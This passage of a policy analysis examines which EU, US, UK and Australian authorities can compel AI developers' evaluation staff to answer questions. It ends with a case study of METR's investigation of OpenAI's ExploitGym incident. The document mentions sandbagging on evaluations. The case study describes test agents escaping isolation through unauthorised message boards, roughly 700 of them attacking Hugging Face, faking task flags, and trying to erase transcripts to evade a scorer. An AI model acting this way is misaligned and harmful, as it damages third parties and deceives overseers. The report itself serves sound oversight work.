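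The implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 requires the Commission to issue a decision specifying the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may extend to every level of access the developer grants its own employees. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation.

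Outside testers rarely get this much access. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these provisions on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, because testers who work only through an external interface can miss serious risks. He cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR said was not robust to the model deliberately underperforming. He also wanted the regulation to state that the Commission can test versions without safeguards as well as the version the public will use. The final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but a developer's own evaluators often work with them, so giving the Commission the same access as an employee should normally include them.

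The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could see which dangers the Commission was testing for and, as Uuk fears, adapt the model's behaviour. But when one of the Commission's runs fails for no obvious reason, the developer's engineers, who are most likely to know why, can't see what happened without logs. The Commission's testers then have to work out the fault alone or reveal part of the test by describing the failure to the company.

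Articles 3 and 4 cover the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally recruits them through an open call and may keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, a duty that Uuk had found missing from the draft, and must keep what they learn confidential. The developer may submit reasons for doubting an expert's suitability.

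Uuk wanted stricter rules on evaluators' past ties to developers, but only from August 2028. Until then, he would let people become evaluators straight after working for a developer, because so few others have the skills. That argument applies at least as strongly to questioning as to testing, because someone who ran evaluations at one developer last year has a good idea of what the team at another would rather not discuss.

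### Does employee-level access include the employees?

Access equal to an employee's does not appear to include the ability to question colleagues, as a new engineer might when asking the person who wrote an evaluation's code why it retries failed runs. Article 92 provides for access to the model through "technical means and tools", and every example in Article 2 of the implementing regulation is technical. Articles 3 and 4 give the appointed experts no right to question staff.

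To go further, the Commission could argue that refusing to explain an undocumented tool is one of the "other constraints" that a developer mustn't impose, and that Article 92 obliges the developer to "supply the information requested". These arguments might well support an order that somebody at the company explain how to operate the model, but probably not an order that a particular virologist explain why she marked an answer wrong. When EU legislators wanted officials to be able to question staff, they wrote that power explicitly into the rules on AI systems. Uuk's seven recommendations for the implementing regulation did not include such a power for models.

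An employee can still go to the AI Office on her own initiative. The office has launched a whistleblower tool, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. The tool helps if she already believes something is wrong, but it is much less useful for ordinary doubts about a grader or a stopping rule, which she may not think worth reporting and which an official would discover only by asking.

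### Fines

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. These include ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly, and failing to provide access to a model for evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding requested records of discarded runs. The fine falls on the company, and Article 101 contains no penalty for an engineer who declines to answer questions.

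Fines also take time. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response, and a company that plans to release a model next month may prefer to argue. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but that neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final regulation doesn't either. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, but it needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, and a vague answer about elicitation would hardly be enough.

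### The interview power for AI systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding Article 75a, which grants much stronger powers. It allows AI Office officials to carry out inspections, during which they may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. The explanations must concern "factors or documents" that relate to the subject and purpose of the inspection. Officials may also enter business premises, examine and copy records, and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police where appropriate.

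If the AI Office has ordered the inspection by a formal decision, it can impose daily penalty payments until the company provides correct and complete answers. The maximum is clumsily worded but is probably 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. This penalty, too, falls on the company, not the employee, so a company whose engineer stays silent has a strong reason to persuade her to speak or to find a colleague who can answer.

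| Power | What it covers | Who answers | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and written answers about a model | The company's representatives or lawyers | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 and 92) | Before a request for model access: internal testing and safeguards | Whoever the company sends | No fine, but a formal request may follow |
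| Evaluation (Article 92) | The model, its code, weights and infrastructure | Nobody; the Commission or its experts run tests | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Inspection (Article 75a) | Certain AI systems and the records about them | Staff, with officials recording the answers | Fines, and daily penalties if a decision ordered the inspection |

The interview power applies only to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. There are some exceptions, such as certain systems provided by police forces and banks. The AI Office also supervises systems that are, or form part of, officially designated very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT might qualify on this ground too, since the Commission has said that it should count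 as a large search engine, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

### From the chatbot to the model

If a company's own team evaluated the model underlying its chatbot, officials inspecting the chatbot could legitimately ask some questions about those evaluations. For example, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards against this. Officials inspecting a chatbot under this ban would want to know what the team tested before release, what it found and what the company did about it. Those are questions about a safety evaluation, even if the team ran it on the model alone.

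Questions about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon are much harder to justify. They concern the duties on models with systemic risk, and the Act covers the supervision of models in a separate section, which includes Articles 91 and 92. The AI Office may inspect under Article 75a only for its tasks "under this Section", meaning the section on enforcing the rules for AI systems. A developer would object that officials can't use a chatbot inspection to obtain interviews that the rules on models don't provide for, and would probably win. In a recital to the amending regulation, the legislators state that the AI Office may not get round the limits on one of its specified powers by relying on a more general one. They were writing about AI systems, but the same reasoning would count against using a power from one section for the purposes of another.

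Information can still pass from one kind of investigation to the other. The AI Office may use what it learns in an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but that appears to mean the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. If an engineer explaining a chatbot's safeguards mentions that the team threw out forty runs of a hacking test, the AI Office could apparently follow up with a request under Article 91. A careful company lawyer would warn the engineer of this beforehand.

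For now, officials have limited grounds for inspecting a chatbot. The Act's most demanding duties on AI systems, those for high-risk uses, don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An inspection before then would mostly concern banned practices or transparency, which have little to do with dangerous-capability tests.

### Staff in California

Officials may enter only premises "located in the Union", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. They therefore can't question evaluation teams at their offices in San Francisco or London, but they can in Paris. The interview power thus most directly affects European developers such as Mistral, although the incidents that alarmed the Commission in 2026 involved American developers.

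The limit explicitly covers entering premises but not asking questions, and Article 75a allows remote inspections as well as on-site ones. Officials could therefore ask to question an engineer in California by video. If the company refused, they could try to penalize it as a business that operates in Europe, wherever its engineers work. The company could reply that compulsory questioning of people in the United States, even by video, exercises EU authority on American soil. The power is only months old, and it is unclear whether the courts would accept either argument.

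The AI Office could avoid this dispute by using another power in the same article, to order a company to provide explanations relating to its AI systems. The wording of that power sets no territorial limit. But the company would again choose who gives the explanation, so the order would be similar to a request for information.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about models in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A law firm writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding.

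The August requests were binding, although their title suggests that developers were free not to reply. They concerned duties on models, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, which the developer has to answer. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A "simple request" under Article 75a carries no duty to answer, although any answer must be accurate, but it exists only for AI systems. The date of the August requests is less certain. 24 August seems more likely than 29 August, because Mätzler is closer to the companies that received the requests and 29 August was a Saturday. There may also have been more than one batch.

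According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training data summaries or taken part in informal dialogues. However, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an October news report, describes the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, as about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 evaluation teams may have had to account for their work.

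The Commission did not at first name the developers that received its requests. A later agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. If so, a developer that talks willingly may avoid a formal request, which gives it a better reason to bring its evaluators to a dialogue than anything in the text of the Act.

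In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law, but it can be a first step towards formal proceedings, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. The article also reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

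### Meetings about Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 the Commission had been in the opposite position. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had released the model, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, only to selected companies. Britain's AISI was already able to test it, and OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's spokesman avoided saying whether it had asked Anthropic for access, so Anthropic may not have been solely responsible for the delay.

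Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen pointed out at the time that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The Commission could therefore now order a test of a model in a similar dispute if it met the conditions of Article 92, but it still couldn't insist on the meetings.

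The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers fully. According to the title of the Agence Europe article, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. They would have to read developers' replies, prepare and oversee evaluations, and conduct any interviews. An hour spent interviewing an evaluation team might save them days of trying to understand an unfamiliar test from its logs, but only if they prepared well enough to ask the right questions.

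### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation would combine access to the model with access to the people who tested it. In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to propose ways of conducting such evaluations, for an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission envisages employee-like access to a developer's "internal models, systems, staff and documentation". Because it includes staff, this access is broader than the employee-level access in the implementing regulation.

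The AI Office wants advice on whether evaluators should see records of incidents and of the developer's internal use of its models, and whether they should hear in advance about new training methods. It also asks how an evaluator could widen the scope of an assessment partway through, how to resolve disputes over such changes, and on what grounds a developer might delay or redact a report. Finally, it asks whether a regulator could grade the evaluators.

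The workshop won't require any developer to admit anyone. If the Commission wanted to place its own experts inside a company, it could already order access to the model under Article 92 and to documents under Article 91, for as long as its decisions specified. To talk with the evaluation team, it would need the company's consent or a change in the law. Legislators could copy most of the wording from Article 75a, but they would have to decide whether the power covers staff outside the EU, such as the teams in San Francisco and London.

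## What can authorities in the United States, Britain and elsewhere require?

Many of the best-known evaluation teams work in California, so American authorities don't face the territorial problem that limits the AI Office. Some of them can compel employees to testify under oath, but they would have to rely on general powers that long predate safety evaluations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has such powers, and so do committees of Congress. The government's specialists in testing models lack them and, like their British colleagues, depend on developers' consent. The officials who know enough to question an evaluation team therefore usually can't compel it to answer, because the bodies with that power have much less experience of such tests.

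### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

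By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access to models is generous, but the announcement mentions neither interviews with a developer's staff nor any consequence for a developer that declines to answer a question.

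The agreements do support "information-sharing", which could easily include conversation. According to NIST (2025), CAISI worked with Britain's AISI in 2025 to help OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and both companies described the improvements they made as a result. People who find a flaw normally have to explain it to the engineers who will fix it, so CAISI's staff have probably spoken to the companies' engineers many times. But those conversations would have been about CAISI's findings, and an engineer may be less forthcoming about the weaknesses of her own team's tests.

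If she declines to say how many runs the team discarded, CAISI cannot impose a fine. It can run the test itself, give less weight to the company's result, or record in its report that the company didn't answer. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which makes the last option much less effective. According to the same article, from November, the centre has a new name (CAISSI), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. As of May, it also had no permanent legal basis.

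Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly tell a federal official something false that matters to the official's work, even in a voluntary conversation where the speaker is not under oath. An engineer may therefore refuse to answer CAISI's questions, but she may not lie. This makes her answers more reliable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to attend the meeting and advise her not to guess.

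### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building will be covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

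The order requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but doesn't mention developers' staff. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. A developer that asks whether its model is covered will presumably have to discuss its own hacking tests with the government, which gives officials a chance to ask how the team ran them. But the developer decides whether to start that discussion. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping with biological weapons might never be discussed.

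The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have technical staff and secure facilities, and don't depend on developers for money. Their staff could also question an evaluation team about classified results, but the proposal is about assessing standards and would need to be extended to cover this.

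### The unpublished framework

The framework's terms might settle whether participation includes talking to evaluation staff, but the White House has not published them. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft at a meeting the White House held in Washington in early August, and that only selected companies would learn the details. An official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official added that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

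Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal agencies for the framework's text on 7 August and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the President to release it. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement about the request, but that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

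Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records that the government sent with its refusal. The 30 records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Most of the others are emails telling developers which trusted partners may have early access to a model. None of the descriptions mentions questioning staff, and seven pages leave little room for detailed rules on interviews. The companies and the government could still have agreed such rules separately, or in conversation.

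One ground for withholding the framework is the national security exemption, which protects only information the government has properly classified. Using that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps part of the document was classified all along, or the government classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. While the framework is withheld, Congress and the public can't tell whether an evaluator who declines a question has broken a commitment her employer made.

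"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy, which gives this account in its lawsuit, says that nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. After this episode, a company might hesitate to refuse an official's question. But Protect Democracy does not suggest in its complaint that the department used the controls to make staff talk, and suspending a product worldwide would be a disproportionate way to find out how a team graded a test.

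Senator Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S.5061), would replace the voluntary system with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Congress would still have to decide whether the review covered staff as well as models. It could require testing but not interviews, as the EU's rules do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Two law firm briefings, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describe its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee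 of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Neither summary mentions questioning by the government, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement. The outside auditor is therefore the person most likely to question an evaluation team under the accord. The law firms describe what the auditor should assess but mention no right to interview anyone, so the company and the auditor would have to settle that in their contract. If an engineer then refused to explain a discarded batch, the auditor could complain to the board committee, which, unlike CAISI, can at least give orders within the company. But the committee answers to the same shareholders as the managers who may want to release the model.

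Officials met the signatories in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts at the end of December will have about a month before that review, which is enough time to read policies and hold some interviews but hardly enough to rerun a serious evaluation, so early access to the staff becomes more valuable.

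The December meeting involved a slightly different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, attended and also have agreements with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia attended but were not among CAISI's five partners in May, while Microsoft was a partner but did not attend. A promise about access to staff made under one arrangement would not automatically apply under the other.

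### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of a British government department and has no statutory power to enter a developer's offices, demand its records or question its employees, so it works by agreement, as CAISI does. AISI has publicly asked developers for regular discussions with their evaluation staff, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention such discussions. If a developer declined, AISI could only test with what it had and say so.

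Cooperation has nonetheless given AISI better access than some regulators have had, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's larger budget probably helps, because a developer's engineers have more reason to spend time with its staff if they may learn something useful about their own model. This access lasts only as long as the company wants what AISI offers. It is least reliable when a team has a result it would prefer not to discuss, which is when a regulator would most like to hear from it.

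### State laws

California's SB 53 is the main American law that deals directly with the safety of the most capable models. Kodama and Chen (2026), two METR researchers, summarise it for developers' employees in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. They explain that the law's stricter rules apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its models. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

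Developers provide all of this information to California in writing. Kodama and Chen's summary includes no duty to make evaluators available to state officials, although the law protects employees who choose to report serious dangers or violations. California would learn from an incident report that a model had evaded its developer's controls. It might not learn that an evaluator had seen hints of this two months earlier, especially since deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as an incident.

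A developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote in its framework that officials could question the evaluation team after each major release, refusing to let them do so would apparently be a violation. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, but one that wanted to look more trustworthy than its competitors could do it without waiting for a new law.

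California can also compel testimony through its attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53. Like other heads of state departments, the attorney general has a general power to subpoena witnesses when investigating violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model without its safeguards, and the attorney general suspects that it skipped this for one release. Investigators could summon the engineer who ran the tests and ask her under oath which version she used. This would probably be the closest thing in American state law to a compulsory interview about a safety evaluation. But the power requires a suspected violation, so it is poorly suited to an official who only wants to understand how the team chose its threshold.

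New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks. The added detail helps investigators question staff, because specific promises are much more useful to them than vague ones. A promise to "conduct rigorous testing" is almost impossible to break, but if a developer commits to running each hacking test at least fifty times, an investigator can ask an engineer how many times she ran it.

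Some proposals, including two California bills introduced in 2025, would rely on private reviewers instead of officials. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. How useful reviewers are under any such law depends on how it words their right of access. A right to "all necessary information" might cover an hour with the virologist who graded a model's answers, or a company might satisfy it with a folder of documents. Legislators who want auditors to hear from staff would do better to say so in the law.

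### The Federal Trade Commission

In 2026, the FTC began investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and compel executives to testify. The FTC can do both through a civil investigative demand, a formal order to produce documents, answer written questions or give oral testimony.

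Oral testimony under such a demand is much more like questioning in court than a technical discussion. An FTC investigator questions the witness under oath while a reporter transcribes, and the witness may bring a lawyer. She can refuse to answer on recognised legal grounds, such as the right not to incriminate herself or the confidentiality of legal advice, but not merely because the question is awkward for her employer. If she refuses without such grounds, the FTC can ask a federal court to order her to answer, and she risks punishment for contempt if she disobeys. The company can challenge the demand before she testifies, which may take longer than a model's launch schedule allows.

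The FTC can address a demand for testimony to a named person or to the company. If it addresses the company, it describes the topics, and the company chooses one or more people to testify about them. Those witnesses must speak for the company, including about facts they don't know personally but the company could reasonably find out. "I wasn't there" is therefore a poor answer from a witness chosen to explain the company's grading, since she could have asked the grader beforehand. Officials in a voluntary meeting have no such protection against a badly prepared witness.

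The FTC has to connect its questions to an unfair or deceptive practice, and not every bad evaluation is one. Suppose a developer tells customers that its model won't help anyone break into computers, although the model did so in three of its evaluation team's last ten tests. The FTC would have good reason to ask the evaluators what they found and whom they told. If the company had said nothing in public about hacking, a deception case would be much weaker. The FTC would then have to argue that releasing the model was unfair, which normally means showing that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits.

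Public commitments therefore give the FTC something to investigate. It has long treated broken promises to consumers as potentially deceptive. A signatory of the White House accord could face this charge if it told customers about an outside audit that never took place, even though the accord is voluntary. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Trump announced the Force on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring notes that it has 120 days to report, so its views should be known around the start of February 2027.

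The FTC has technologists, but questioning an evaluation team well requires people who have run such tests themselves. CAISI could lend it some, but if developers thought that CAISI's staff were helping to prepare an enforcement case, they would probably send lawyers to the next technical meeting. Hiring an outside expert would cost the FTC more but avoid harming CAISI's relationships with developers.

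### Congress

House and Senate committees can subpoena documents and named witnesses, including individual evaluators. A committee needs a legitimate legislative purpose, which is easy to show when Congress is considering laws on the subject, but it does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Its questions can therefore cover more than the FTC's. A committee could ask a virologist what she thought of her company's whole approach to testing. Her answer would be useful for writing a statute but probably irrelevant to a deception case.

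Refusing to comply with a congressional subpoena can be a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. The House or Senate must first vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, so an administration friendly to the company can let the matter drop. Witnesses may also rely on their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Committees get most testimony through negotiation rather than subpoenas, which lets the company offer someone senior and well rehearsed instead of the person the committee wanted.

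In a public hearing, members often have only five minutes each to question witnesses. Committees can instead have their staff question witnesses in private, for hours if necessary, with a transcript. This format would suit an evaluation team best, provided the committee hires someone who understands the answers. But the committee generally decides later what to publish, and a developer has fewer ways to prevent publication than it would with a regulator.

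### Compulsory questioning in Britain and Australia

Other British bodies have stronger powers than AISI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company's officers and employees to attend an interview when it investigates a possible breach of the Online Safety Act 2023. Ignoring the requirement without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The Act covers services that let users share content or search the internet, including some chatbots. It deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, so Ofcom could ask an evaluator whether she had tested that a chatbot refuses to produce illegal images, but would struggle to justify questions about attacks on power stations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a similar interview power for suspected breaches of data-protection law.

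As in the EU, these interview powers don't cover a model's most dangerous capabilities. But Britain's AISI already has staff who could ask about them. A law compelling developers to answer AISI's questions would be short to draft, but it would make AISI's specialists potential opponents of the developers, who might then share less of what they now share freely. One way to limit this risk would be to give the power to a separate regulator that could bring in AISI's experts only for a formal investigation.

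Select committees of the British Parliament can summon witnesses but have little practical means of forcing someone abroad to attend. In 2018 a committee investigating disinformation repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg to testify, but Facebook sent other executives, including its chief technology officer. An AI company whose evaluators live in San Francisco could likewise choose whom to send.

In October 2026, Australia's Parliament held a hearing on an AI incident, OpenAI's breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and take evidence in private. The public has an interest in hearing what happened to a government service that holds health information, and an executive can explain that in open session. A detailed account of how the breach worked could help someone repeat it, so a committee would do better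 to hear it in private from an engineer who has read the logs.

### Can an executive answer for the evaluators?

Companies tend to send executives when an authority asks for testimony, and executives are the right witnesses for some questions. An executive knows who approved the release, how much time and computing power the evaluation team received, and whether a competitor's launch affected the release date. A junior evaluator may know none of this, and it would be unfair to make her defend a decision she advised against.

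An executive is less able to answer questions about the test itself. Suppose a team ran a hacking evaluation, changed the prompt four times and stopped when the score reached 48%, just below a threshold of 50%. An executive can report that the team considered its elicitation adequate, but the evaluator can say whether the score was still rising, what she would have tried next and why she didn't. If the executive asks her before the hearing, the authority will hear her answers second-hand, after the company's lawyers have had a chance to revise them. The executive also can't answer follow-up questions that nobody foresaw.

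The FTC's way of choosing witnesses by topic is a reasonable compromise. An authority could list the decisions it wants to understand and require the company to send someone who made or directly took part in each. It would then hear from an executive about the release and from an engineer about the prompts, without having to learn the team's names first. It should also be able to ask for a particular person, in case the logs show that someone else made the decision.

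Sending the evaluator exposes her to risks that an executive is better placed to bear. If she carelessly misstates under oath how many times a test was run, she can be accused of lying. The lawyer beside her may represent the company, whose interests could differ from hers, so she may need her own lawyer. An authority that mainly wants to understand a test can reduce these risks by letting her consult the logs, correct the transcript afterwards and answer "I don't remember" without penalty. This would probably also make her answers more accurate.

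## What have outside reviewers learned by talking to developers' staff?

The best evidence on what evaluation staff can tell an outsider comes from reviews by the non-profit METR. Each developer took part voluntarily and kept at least some control over what METR published. METR learned several things that the developers had not made public, and a few of them changed what the published results meant. But it nearly always received internal records as well, and it rarely identified which facts came from conversations.

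### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and an unusually full account of their access. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then had them back twice in August, for six days in total. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own technical report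 on the same day as theirs.

The investigators asked to speak to researchers looking into the incident, and spoke to nine "in some depth". They asked what these researchers made of the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and an archive of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

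The most widely reported finding came from the records. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, whereas people had previously believed that only one or two were responsible. Interviews could hardly have produced that count, because OpenAI's researchers were still working out what had happened.

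Asking about the data seems to have been more productive. On their first visit the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. They asked how OpenAI had chosen these, and learned on the second visit that OpenAI had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Transcripts chosen that way can show how an attack worked but not what share of the agents took part. The investigators noted this gap in a draft. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. METR says that the extra visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. A regulator that had received the first 285 transcripts in reply to a written request might never have thought to ask how they were chosen.

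Only two substantive points in the report clearly come from staff. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which OpenAI also disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. One researcher added that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, the agents may have joined the attack partly because they treated requests from other agents as instructions. That would suggest a different remedy from one aimed at agents that cheat on their own initiative. But only one researcher said this, and the agreed scope didn't allow the investigators to follow it up.

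METR also understands that OpenAI had never set up an automated check of the agents' transcripts for cheating. That information must have come from inside OpenAI, although METR doesn't say how. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything. They then spent days trying to fake or erase their transcripts, because they believed that an automated scorer would read them and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The transcripts could show this belief, but only the scorer's code, or someone who knew the scorer, could show that it was wrong. Without that information, a reader might assume that OpenAI checked the transcripts for cheating.

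OpenAI had considerable control over the result. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. OpenAI's staff could also have begun to answer the excluded questions in an afternoon.

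The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish thirty. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything else important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it hadn't. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with the power to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

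### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

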